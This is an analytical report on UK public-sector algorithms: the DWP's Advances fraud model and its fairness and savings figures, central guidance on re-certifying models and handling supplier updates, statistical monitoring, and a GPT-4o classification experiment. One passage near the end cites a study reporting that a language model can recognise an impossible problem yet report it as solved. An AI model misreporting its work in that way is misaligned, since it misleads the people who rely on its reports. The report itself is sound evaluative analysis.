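The second column of ratios depends on caseworkers being right. The DWP counts a flag as correct if the caseworker refused the advance, and elsewhere in the assessment it describes these requests as "confirmed to be fraudulent". But a caseworker may refuse because a claimant couldn't find a document in time, or because an unfamiliar foreign document looked wrong. Those refusals would still count as correct flags, while a flagged fraudster who satisfied the caseworker would count as a false alarm.

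This particularly affects the nationality result. If caseworkers were slightly too ready to refuse foreign applicants, a larger share of the flags on that group would count as "correct", and a ratio of 0.97 could hide a model that was wrong about non-UK nationals more often. The control cases don't solve this, since the same caseworkers judge them. Even if hiding the flag stops caseworkers from deferring to the model, they may still share its biases, especially when it was trained on past investigators' judgements.

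The DWP could check some refusals against later events, since it presumably knows how many people it refused an advance and then accepted for Universal Credit on the same details. It could also have a second caseworker decide a sample of requests without seeing the first decision. Both checks would be imperfect, but better than treating every refusal as fraud.

### The requests nobody checks

When the model does not flag a request, the DWP usually pays the same day and no caseworker reviews the request. If it was fraudulent, the DWP may never find out. A model looks better than it is when outcomes are known only for the cases it flags, because most of the fraud it misses is never recorded, although its false alarms are.

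They can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose that in the example above, 300 of every 10,000 requests are fraudulent among both UK and non-UK nationals. Caseworkers would catch 20 of the frauds by UK nationals and 44 of those by non-UK nationals, because the model sent them more files from the second group. The other 280 and 256 would go unrecorded. The department's records would therefore show more than twice as much fraud per head among non-UK nationals, and if the DWP retrained the model on those records, it would flag even more of them.

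The DWP uses a control group to avoid this circularity. It sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, partly to find out what the model misses. It combines these with a random sample of high-risk requests and compares the refusal rate in the combined sample with the rate among all the requests the model flagged. The DWP reports that, on this comparison, the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud.

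The DWP's statement that the sample combines the two kinds of request "in equal proportions" is slightly puzzling. If that meant half and half, with no adjustment, the model could not score above 2, because the sample's refusal rate would be at least half the flagged rate even if caseworkers refused none of the low-risk requests. The model scored 2.9, so the DWP either reweighted the sample to match all requests or meant that it took the same percentage of each kind. Either method would make the score a fair comparison with random selection, but the department should explain which it used.

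Taking the 2.9 at face value, the ceiling on flags puts a limit on how much fraud the model finds:

share of fraud found = share of requests flagged × 2.9

The model flags fewer than 4% of requests, so it finds less than 12% of those that caseworkers would refuse if they reviewed every request. Other controls will catch some of the rest. The department's headline of "around 3 times more effective" is true, but it describes how often flagged requests are refused, not the share of refusable requests that the model finds.

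Most flags are probably wrong, too. More than half would be right only if caseworkers refused more than 17% of requests picked at random. The DWP estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25, or at most 7.5% of the money paid. If caseworkers refused 7.5% of requests picked at random, about 22% of flags would be right.

The fairness analysis does not use the control group to compare ages or nationalities, which is a missed opportunity. Such a comparison would show whether non-UK nationals' requests are fraudulent more often, without relying on the model to choose which requests caseworkers see. About 750 random requests from each group would be enough to give the DWP a four-in-five chance of detecting a refusal rate of 6% in one group against 3% in the other. However, several hundred more people who have done nothing to attract attention might wait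 a day for their money.

### Characteristics the DWP did not test

Age was the only protected characteristic in the published analysis. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity and religion. The DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people gave an answer, and the response rate among claimants whom the model flagged was below that threshold. The DWP could analyse age because everyone gives a date of birth.

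The 70% rule is reasonable for most statistics, since those who answer may differ from those who don't. Here it means that the DWP has no published evidence on race, sex or religion for the people the model flags. The DWP could survey a few thousand flagged claimants and follow up with those who don't reply, which would take some effort but no new technology. Amnesty International therefore went too far when it wrote, in evidence to MPs, that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall, 2026).

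The assessment also covers nationality, illness and couples, but the DWP warns that none of them can stand in for a protected characteristic. This is fair for illness and couples, because a reported illness may not amount to a disability and a couple may not be married. The DWP also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, but section 9 of the Equality Act defines race as including nationality. The figure of 2.27 for non-UK nationals is therefore much closer to a finding about race than the department suggests.

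The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into the model and closed the matter in August 2026. Its staff met the DWP, visited a site and saw classified information. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, and concludes that the model puts EU citizens at no greater risk of disadvantage.

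The inspection is useful evidence, and a confidential visit is a good way to check a system whose details could help fraudsters. But the reason given for the conclusion does not fully support it. Amsterdam also left nationality out of its model, and the model was still biased by nationality. The DWP's own figures show the same bias in its model. EU citizens may fare better than other foreign nationals, but the published figures do not separate them.

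Parliament has not had much more success in getting figures. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the DWP collected data on errors and false positives from algorithmic fraud detection tools. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), the minister replied that this was "not a term we use in DWP" and pointed to the new fairness assessment. In October 2026 another MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and said that the DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is presumably accurate, since the Advances model refers requests to caseworkers, not investigators.

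### What the model saves

Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, gave MPs the first figures on the model's results in December 2025. He reported that caseworkers had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The National Audit Office, in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, estimates that the model has saved £4.4 million since May 2022. The office also reports that the department's counter-fraud work as a whole saved £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025. The model therefore contributed about 0.1% of the total.

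Even that slightly overstates the model's value, because random checks would have found some of the same fraud. If the model is 2.9 times as good as random selection, checking the same number of requests at random would have led to about 2,400 refusals. The other 4,600 are attributable to the model and worth £3.3 million at most. Trendall's colleagues asked the DWP whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model, and it did not clarify.

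Beyond direct savings, the DWP argues that the model and other new controls together prevented far more fraud than caseworkers caught, and that the model helped to cut advances fraud by more than half. Fraudsters may well give up on a system that catches them more often, but the evidence for the department's claims is weak. It estimated advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021-22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024-25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen at all, and nobody has separated the model's effect from that of the other controls.

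Schofield said the ranges are wide because the DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. But caseworkers already decide the randomly chosen requests in the control group, and the DWP relies on that sample to say that the model is three times as good as chance. It could therefore at least publish the refusal rate it found, although a quick decision on an advance is not a full investigation and the sample may be too small to measure rare fraud precisely.

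The department has a stronger case when it compares the model with checking everyone. It used to call in every claimant, but now it flags fewer than 4 in 100, and if the caseworker approves the request, the median delay is one day. That is a small burden for most people, although the median doesn't show the longest waits and the figure excludes anyone whom a caseworker wrongly refused. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project thinks the low savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. They do, but answering them requires knowing how much the model costs to run and how many people it delays, and the DWP has published neither figure.

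The department withheld 17 fields of the transparency record because, it said, they could help criminals. That is easy to defend for some fields, such as the details of the training data, but not for the model's version. A version number is useless to a fraudster, and outsiders need it to tell whether two years' results describe the same model. Selman points out that people can complain if a department misuses this exemption in a freedom of information reply, and have the decision enforced, but they have no such route for a transparency record.

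### After the promise to retrain

According to the transparency record, the DWP retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment reveals disparities. The July 2025 assessment revealed disparities. In April 2026 Trendall reported that details of the retraining would come in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. The permanent secretary wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

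However, a retrained model could find more fraud and still flag non-UK nationals twice as often. The DWP does not seem to have published a fairness assessment for 2025-26, and in August 2026 the IMA was still referring to the one from July 2025. Because the February 2024 figures are largely blacked out, only one year of usable ratios is public, which isn't enough to show a trend.

The DWP is now turning to Universal Credit overpayments, which came to £6.4 billion in 2024-25, over 100 times the highest estimate for advances, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Its main response is Targeted Case Review. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* reports that by March 2025 about 6,000 people were working on the reviews and had checked 1.15 million claims, saving an estimated £581 million. In November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model to choose which claims to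 review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). It again promised that staff would make all the decisions, and researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

A review places a greater burden on people than a one-day delay, and it can reveal underpayments by the DWP as well as overpayments, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. An evaluation of the new model should count both.

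The DWP has a far better baseline for this test than it had for advances, because it already measures fraud and error in a random sample of Universal Credit claims. If it published how often the claims picked by the model prove incorrect, outsiders could compare that rate with the rate in the random sample.

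## United Kingdom: central guidance on re-certification and model updates

The DWP has not said what test result would make it switch off its Advances model. Central government now has guidance that would provide such a criterion. It sets minimum accuracy levels, limits on the gap between groups, and a response to each kind of model update. Most of this guidance is in a 2025 testing framework and a May 2026 operating model. Neither is legally binding, and a service that followed the operating model exactly would sometimes pause unnecessarily and sometimes keep running when it should have stopped.

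### The 2025 testing framework

Government software testers held a workshop on AI in March 2025 and published a beta version of a shared framework in June, according to *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) by the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), now part of the Government Digital Service (GDS). The framework, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), has 11 principles, a list of checks for each phase from planning to live monitoring, and nine modules of tests that a team can combine to suit its system. It covers fixed rules as well as machine learning. If a benefit has an income limit of £20,000, for example, testers should try a claimant who earns exactly £20,000.

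Under the framework, teams retest whenever the model, its data or the surrounding software changes. They also keep every version, because otherwise nobody can reproduce a fault or audit a change. The examples include rerunning all tests after each monthly update and auditing fairness once a year. Teams should be able to measure how often staff override the system, how often they reverse its decisions and how long it takes to shut the system down. The framework also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes, a concern also raised about Allegheny's newer screeners.

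Boban describes the framework as "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and leaves departments to choose their own pass marks. This is sensible for a document that has to cover both chatbots and points tables, but a department could follow it faithfully and still set very low pass marks.

### Four tiers and four phases

CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), the operating model, is much more specific. It sorts services into four risk tiers:

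| Tier | Examples | Accuracy floor | Largest gap in accuracy between groups | If a supplier changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, low | Searching non-personal content | 70% | 15 points | Notify the owner |
| R2, medium | Drafting aids for staff | 85% | 10 points | Rerun the tests and check for new bias |
| R3, high | Benefits triage, prioritising cases | 92% | 5 points | Pause, revalidate, update the public record |
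| R4, critical | Decisions with legal or safety consequences, vulnerable groups | 95% | 3 points | Halt until revalidated and signed off |

A service that drops below its floor has to pause. Departments can set stricter figures, but need approval from a senior AI governance board to relax them.

The tier also determines who checks the service. R4 requires independent assurance and an external audit, while R3 relies on formal validation and expert panels. Benefits triage is an R3 example, even though many claimants are vulnerable and a wrong decision has legal consequences, which are both marks of R4. The service's product owner is accountable for choosing the tier and has an obvious reason to prefer R3, because it does not require an external audit.

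Each service goes through four phases, with a different question at each:

- Pilot: is the idea worth pursuing, and can the team identify the risks?
- Managed beta: does the service work safely with a few users under controlled conditions?
- Beta: does it work safely with real users and real data?
- Live: is it safe and reliable at scale, including when the AI degrades, fails or changes?

The pilot questions are particularly good because they require a team to explain which options without AI it considered and what would cause it to stop or redesign the system. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients raised much the same issue when it questioned whether the city should screen every applicant.

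The team collects its answers in an evidence pack built from eight templates, including a description of the model, a tracker that links each claim to its evidence, a log of decisions at each phase and a form for reporting incidents. Assessors can use a four-point scale to judge the answers. An answer such as "We have tested this" earns one point. To earn four, an answer must include results, a control for each risk, a named owner and a plan to learn from what happens.

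An auditor would find the pack useful, but none of its eight templates is for a decision about an individual claimant. The operating model requires a defined appeal route for R3 services, and a service should pause if it misses its deadline on more than 5% of complaints or appeals. This test doesn't measure how many appeals succeed, so Robodebt could have passed it by cancelling debts promptly.

Services in the upper tiers must also be re-certified every quarter, but the operating model is inconsistent about which ones. Its tier descriptions include quarterly re-certification only for R4, while its list of evidence for live services includes a quarterly record for both R3 and R4. A benefits triage team could reasonably interpret the requirement either way.

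Five kinds of change trigger a new check between those dates: a new prompt or setting, retraining, a new version of the department's own model, a change by the supplier, and an update to the documents the AI draws on. For an R3 service, retraining means repeating the full evaluation with expert review. A new version of the department's own model is used for 5% of cases, then 25%, then all of them, with a switch to turn it off.

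The operating model applies a rule of "no silent updates" to every tier. Each change must be recorded in a register of models and in the service's decision log, and from R2 upwards also in the service's public transparency record. This would remedy a common failing found in the Dutch audits, where several organisations could not show who could change their algorithms.

### Legal status and uptake

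The operating model describes seven of its requirements as mandatory and lists rules that departments may not redefine, but it is guidance. The page that links to it, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, has a notice marking the page as an alpha version and not an official GOV.UK page, and labels its content "work in progress". The operating model also reads like a draft in places, for instance where it counts four kinds of update and then lists five. Some of its requirements bind departments anyway, because data protection and equality law apply to every service and central government must publish transparency records.

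The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), one of the operating model's sources, has a more official status because the government published it on GOV.UK in September. It starts from the view that an AI system has no "final version" to validate. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, multiply the two, and compare the result with the level of risk their organisation accepts. The impact scale isn't much help to a benefits office, because it classes any delay of more than 24 hours as catastrophic, so a two-day delay scores the same as a two-month one. The toolkit is also less strict about updates, suggesting that teams "may consider" reassessing risks when the underlying model changes.

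There is little public evidence that departments use either the testing framework or the operating model. Staff from the Home Office, the DWP, NHS England and other bodies reviewed the testing framework, and a reader of the launch post promised to share it with colleagues, but this shows interest more than use. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) mentions neither document. The guide came out in the same month as the operating model, so leaving that out is not evidence of disuse, but the testing framework had been public for almost a year. The guide also notes that departments apply central guidance themselves and that their maturity varies. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* still says that GDS "is creating" central guidance.

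### A supplier replaces its model

Suppose a benefits office uses a supplier's language model to read new claims and move urgent ones, such as those from people facing eviction, to the front of the queue. Officials decide every claim. The office has put the service in R3, and the supplier now replaces the model.

1. The office learns of the change. If the contract doesn't require notice, the office can run the same old claims through the system every night and look for different answers.
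2. The service owner records the change and pauses the AI. The operating model sets a "presumption to pause" until the office has revalidated the new version. Staff sort the claims by hand, which they should have rehearsed during the beta phases.
3. The team runs the new version on 400 old claims for which experts have agreed the right answer. The old version got 376 right (94%), and the new one gets 364 right (91%), which is below the floor.
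4. The team compares the two versions claim by claim. The new version gets 20 claims wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 8 of the old one's mistakes. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time.
5. The team runs the other R3 tests. The gap in accuracy between groups must be no more than 5 points, no more than 2% of outputs may contain unsupported claims, and the system must correctly refuse at least 95% of unsafe or irrelevant requests.
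6. The senior responsible owner, the official answerable for the service, keeps it paused. The office can return to the old version if the supplier still offers it, rewrite its instructions to the model and test again, or go back to sorting by hand.
7. If a later version passes, the office updates its public transparency record and restarts the service.

Using the same claims for both versions makes the fourth step much more sensitive. If the office had tested each version on a separate sample of 400, chance could easily have explained the 3-point fall. But *AI Assurance* points out that even an unchanged language model can score differently on different days, so the team should run each version several times. Equal scores would not show that the versions behave the same, since two versions that are both 93% accurate can disagree on up to 14% of claims if they get different claims wrong.

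The rule against silent updates applies to the department, but the department can only record changes it knows about. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) suggests that government contracts should require suppliers to keep version histories and give departments access to raw logs. Departments may struggle to get these terms. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) describes the public sector as dependent on a few large technology companies, and the government as "worryingly comfortable" with this.

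The operating model's table of responses also doesn't require anyone to find urgent claims that a new version has already pushed down the queue. If the office notices a change three weeks late, it could find them by running those three weeks of claims through the old version, or by having staff reread the ones marked as routine.

Pausing can also harm people in urgent need, who may wait longer when staff sort claims by hand. If the new version were slightly worse than the old one but much better than sorting by hand, keeping it running could do less harm than pausing. Pausing is still a good default, because an office that pauses only after finding a problem has to test the new version on real claimants first.

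### What a sample of 400 can show

The new version failed at 91% against a floor of 92%, but a sample of 400 cannot measure accuracy that precisely. At the floor, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.027, or 2.7 points

For the gap between two groups with 200 claims each, it is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.053, or 5.3 points

The margin of error on the gap is therefore wider than the 5-point limit. The operating model requires a confidence interval only at R4, so an R3 service could pass or fail without anyone calculating these margins. The table shows the approximate chance of a misleading result from a single test that uses 400 claims to measure overall accuracy and 200 claims in each group to measure the gap.

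| True state of the service | Misleading result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 93% accurate | Fails the 92% floor | 19% |
| 90% accurate | Passes the 92% floor | 10% |
| Two groups, both 92% accurate | Gap measures more than 5 points | 5% |
| Two groups, 96% and 88% accurate | Gap measures 5 points or less | 15% |
| Five groups, all 92% accurate | Largest gap measures more than 5 points | 30% |

The last row matters because the limit applies to the largest gap between any two protected groups. The more groups an office compares, the more likely it is that one of them does badly by chance, so an office that examined only two groups would look fairer than one that examined five.

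A larger sample of about 1,400 claims in each of two groups would reduce the margin of error on the gap to 2 points. But an expert would have to establish the right answer for all 2,800 claims. At half an hour each, that is most of a year's work for one person. An office could spread the work over the year, or at least treat a result near the limit as a reason to check more claims before it decides.

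Overall accuracy can hide failures on rare cases, even with a larger sample. If 2% of claims are urgent, a system that never marks a claim as urgent is 98% accurate and passes even the R4 floor. Adding more urgent claims to the test set exposes this failure, but the accuracy figure then depends on how many the team adds. The accuracy gap between groups can also hide a large disparity. In the worked example for the DWP's Advances model, the model wrongly flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, yet the difference was only 2.3 percentage points. The operating model would be better with separate limits on missed cases and false alarms, each measured by group.

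### Monthly tests and false alarms

Repeated testing also increases the risk of a false alarm. If a stable service has a 5% chance of failing each monthly test by chance alone, its probability of failing at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, explains that any fixed-sample test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model never changes.

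One trigger in the operating model limits the risk of pausing a service over a false alarm, and another increases it. The first pauses a service if a drift alert lasts for more than one monitoring cycle without action. The chance of two false alarms in a row at some point in a year of monthly tests is only about 3%. The second pauses a service if the gap between groups widens "over 2 cycles". If that means two increases in a row, there is about an 85% chance that random variation will produce them at least once in a year of monthly measurements, even if the true gap doesn't change, because three random measurements come out in rising order one time in six.

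Software that watches for changes in the incoming data can be even worse. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 cases, and on one or two days when it had 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, an older statistical method, almost never raised a false alarm at any batch size. Staff at a small benefits office that installed the wrong detector would soon learn to ignore its alarms. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real changes, although the paper's detailed results show the same numbers of false alarms with and without them.

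Sequential tests are a better remedy because they let an office check the results as often as it likes while limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *WATCH* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. Recent researchers explain it in terms of betting.

An analyst starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the triage service gets no more than 8% of cases wrong. Each time an expert checks a case, the pot doubles if the service was wrong, and shrinks to 0.84 / 0.92 = 0.913 of its size if the service was right. At an error rate of exactly 8%, the bet is fair:

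0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × 0.913 = 1

At a lower error rate, the analyst loses money on average. In a game that is fair or worse, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the analyst plays. So if the office raises an alarm when the pot reaches £20, it has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the service.

If the service were only 84% accurate from the start, the pot would reach £20 after about 100 checked cases on average, a quarter of the monthly sample. At 88%, it would take roughly 1,000 cases. Sequential tests therefore detect large falls quickly and small ones slowly, though an analyst who wants to catch small falls sooner can place more cautious bets.

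A pot that has shrunk during a good year takes a long time to recover when the model decays. Farran therefore divides the £1 among every possible starting date, so that some of the money is always available to bet on a recent change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the average error since launch, which has the same weakness. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 15% after a year, the average would take more than five months to pass 8%.

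The guarantee against false alarms also depends on the data. For the tests examined in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026), it holds only if the order of the data carries no information. On five streams of real forecasts, Han and Qu traced the monitor's alarms to the data, not to how they had built the test. Benefit claims also follow patterns over time, such as a rush of changed rents every April. Han and Qu recommend calibration checks, which in a benefits office would mean measuring how often the monitor raises an alarm when staff know that nothing has gone wrong.

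A change in the data may even be a sign that the model is working. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) repeats the argument that an effective model should change the world it operates in. For example, if a fraud model deters fraudsters, the claims it receives will change. The office should therefore monitor errors wherever it can, and treat a change in the claims as a reason to look more closely.

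Errors are harder to monitor when the right answer arrives months later or not at all. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) proposes using substitute measures in the meantime and presents sequential tests as the proper foundation, but its evaluation uses fixed thresholds. No British guidance described here requires sequential tests, but an office could start by running the betting calculation in a spreadsheet.

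### Chakraborty's four phases

Farran's monitor looks for changes in how well a model's predictions match events, so it would never raise an alarm about a model that had been equally wrong since launch. Someone still has to establish how well the system works when it goes live. Chakraborty makes this one of four phases of assurance:

- Pre-deployment: the team looks for risks and decides whether the system is fit to launch.
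- Model activation: it records a baseline at go-live, including the mix of cases, accuracy and differences between groups, and sets the thresholds for alarms.
- Operational response: staff compare live results with the baseline and step in when they diverge.
- Closed-loop learning: the department investigates what went wrong and shares the lessons with others.

Chakraborty compared these phases with four sets of guidance that British departments encounter. Guidance is "dense" where it specifies both the activity and how to do it, "partial" where it only names the activity or covers part of it, and "implicit" where a reader has to infer the activity.

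| Phase | NIST risk framework | OECD principles | EU AI Act | UK AI Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Model activation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Operational response | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Closed-loop learning | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

Coverage is weakest for the baseline at go-live and for learning across departments. The table leaves out the two main documents in this section, but neither gap is fully filled by them. The testing framework calls for baseline figures at deployment, but its examples are response times and the number of requests handled, which would not reveal bias against any group. Under the operating model, teams define a baseline during the pilot, before the service has handled its full range of claimants.

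Chakraborty is not entirely clear about when to take the baseline either. One passage describes a baseline from "live-like data", while an example uses the first weeks of live operation. Using live operation is much safer, given how differently Amsterdam's model behaved on real applicants.

Shared learning would be especially useful when a supplier changes a model. If ten departments used the same model, each would have to pause and test it separately, and the first to find a fault would have no established way to warn the others. The toolkit encourages departments to send their risk logs to the centre, but this is voluntary, and the logs list possible risks rather than what went wrong.

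*Beyond the Questionnaire* is a concept paper, and nobody has yet tested whether its phases improve anything. Chakraborty coded the comparison alone and refined the model in about six discussions with officials from two departments, neither of which has endorsed it. Chakraborty is the founder and chief executive of Responsible Systems Ltd, which builds tools for model activation and operational response, and discloses this as a material conflict of interest.

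The conflict of interest matters most for the claim that guidance neglects the baseline, because the company could sell products to fill that gap. However, readers can check the comparison against public documents, and participants in the NIST workshops had independently raised the same problem. Chakraborty has less to gain commercially from the argument for shared learning, because government would do most of that work.

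The proposed evaluation would follow three to five departments for six to twelve months before they adopt the model and at least eighteen months afterwards, so results are very unlikely before the end of 2028. It would measure how quickly departments detect problems, how quickly they tell senior officials and how often the same problem recurs. Detection times will be difficult to compare, because a department without a baseline may not know when a problem began.

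## An experiment on parliamentary questions: what an accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy floor, such as those in the UK operating model, treats two systems with the same score as equally good. Yorke's experiment shows how differently two such systems can handle the same cases. It used GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, to sort questions to the prime minister by policy topic. Nobody's benefit payments depended on the answers, but public bodies increasingly want this kind of sorting. The UK government, for example, is developing Consult, a tool that finds themes in public responses to consultations.

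### Eight versions of one classifier

The questions come from the Comparative Agendas Project, in which researchers code political texts by topic. Political scientists use counts of the texts on each topic as evidence. *Policy Representation by Party Leaders and Followers* (Bevan and John, 2016) used more than 9,000 Prime Minister's Questions from 1997 to 2008 to compare the topics that party leaders and backbenchers raise. Yorke drew 1,200 questions from the same period, with 60 from almost every one of the 21 topics. A label counted as correct if it matched the human coders' label.

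The default version gave GPT-4o a description of each topic, a coding rule and six worked examples. Each of the other seven versions changed one thing, for instance by removing the examples, asking the model to reason first or telling it the historical period. An office could reasonably have chosen any of the eight.

Their accuracy ran from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The lowest floor in the operating model is 70%, so the best version would pass and the default, at 69.6%, would fail. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels from different versions. Yorke's figures divide the 1,199 questions with a complete set of answers as follows:

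| Compared with the human label | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All eight versions match | 717 | 59.8% |
| Some versions match | 215 | 17.9% |
| None matches, and all eight give the same label | 191 | 15.9% |
| None matches, and the versions differ | 76 | 6.3% |

The 24.3% figure depends partly on the number of versions, because adding another can raise it but not lower it. If an office replaced the default with one of the other versions, between 5.0% and 11.6% of labels would change. This range is a better guide to the effect of a single change, which would still relabel thousands of items in a collection of 100,000.

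### What "70% accurate" means for one person

Suppose two systems decide the same ten claims. One gets claims 1, 2 and 3 wrong, and the other gets claims 3, 4 and 5 wrong. Both are 70% accurate, but the results for claims 1, 2, 4 and 5 depend on which system the office bought. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it also affects models trained on past cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small changes in how medical models were trained changed the predictions for individual patients, although the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

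Someone who hears that a system is 70% accurate will probably assume a 70% chance that it is right about them. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions were right on about 60% of questions and all eight were wrong on 22%. On the other 18%, any given version was right about half the time. The average also hides differences between topics. On questions about public lands, only 40 of the eight versions' 480 answers matched the human label. The 70% comes from a sample in which most topics have equal numbers of questions, so accuracy on an ordinary year's questions could be higher or lower.

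It would be more useful for the person to know whether another reasonable choice of model would change their result. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with a conflict ratio. A developer trains many models of similar accuracy and calculates the share that give the less common answer for that person. If 80 of 200 models flag a claimant and 120 do not, the ratio is 80 / 200 = 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5. An office could leave the flag off such cases and send them to an official. If all the models agreed, the ratio would be zero, but they could still be wrong.

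Different scores do not always lead to different decisions. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two similarly accurate models for a selective American university and showed admissions officers a score from one of them, chosen at random. For 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, the two models gave different score bands. When officers saw the higher of two differing scores, the admission rate was only 0.42 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

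This is less reassuring than it looks. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, and the margin of error allows an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise their chances by about a quarter. The officers also reviewed each application alongside its score, whereas a fraud flag can determine whose file an official opens.

### A question about a women's refuge

In March 2006 an MP asked the prime minister for more support for victims of domestic violence. A refuge in the MP's area was running out of money, and women there could end up homeless. The human coders filed the question under Law and Crime. Five versions of the classifier did the same, and three chose Social Welfare.

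Both labels are reasonable, but each leaves out part of the question. Suppose an official counts Social Welfare questions to see whether MPs are worried about support services. The count would include the refuge question under three of the eight versions. An official counting questions about crime would find it under the other five. Recording two topics for such questions would avoid the problem.

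One question hardly matters, but these choices add up across many. Every version put the same five topics at the top, so any version would do for a broad picture. The order of the topics was less stable. Government Operations' share ranged from 13.2% to 17.0% across versions and International Affairs' from 12.6% to 16.0%, and the two swapped places under three versions. An office would need to check a ranking under several versions before publishing it.

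The refuge example also shows why 70% is a better score than it sounds, since three versions lost a mark there for a defensible answer. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) had three people label about 400 Croatian parliamentary speeches with almost the same topics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people ranged from 0.59 to 0.68, and their agreement with GPT-4o ranged from 0.60 to 0.64. A second human coder might therefore have done no better than the model on Yorke's questions.

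### The same version, run five times

Yorke also ran the default version five times without changing anything. The temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, so the model should always have picked its most likely next word. Even so, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, and 65 questions changed label at least once.

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, explains why this happens with models in the cloud. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. Requests may also go to different hardware. When two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which can alter everything after it.

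If 2.78% of labels differ between runs, an office that classified 100,000 letters twice would get different labels for about 2,780 of them. An auditor who reran the model and got a different answer could not conclude that anyone had tampered with the record. An appeals officer who reran it might reverse a result by chance. Only the stored output shows what the model answered at the time.

Yorke's own records have gaps. The experiment originally had 17 versions, but labels and scores survive for only eight versions. The raw outputs were lost when someone deleted the cloud environment that held them. The five repeats took place about five months after the main comparison, using the supplier's general name for the model instead of a dated version. Some of the differences between versions may therefore reflect a change in GPT-4o.

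The same puzzle arose with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026). The model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 deliberately flawed problems in three runs. In a later run with the same prompts and model name, it rejected 12. The researchers could not tell whether the supplier had changed the model or whether its answers varied more than the first three runs had shown.

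### Why agreement is a weak check

An obvious remedy is to run several versions and trust only unanimous answers. In Yorke's experiment, this keeps 908 questions and raises the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. A supplier could truthfully quote the higher figure, even though it excludes a quarter of the cases, including half of those on public lands.

The filter is still useful if staff deal with the disputed cases. But it keeps the 191 questions on which all eight versions agreed with each other and disagreed with the human coders. These are just over half of the default's mismatches. Some may be the coders' mistakes, but all eight versions use the same model, so their answers are hardly independent.

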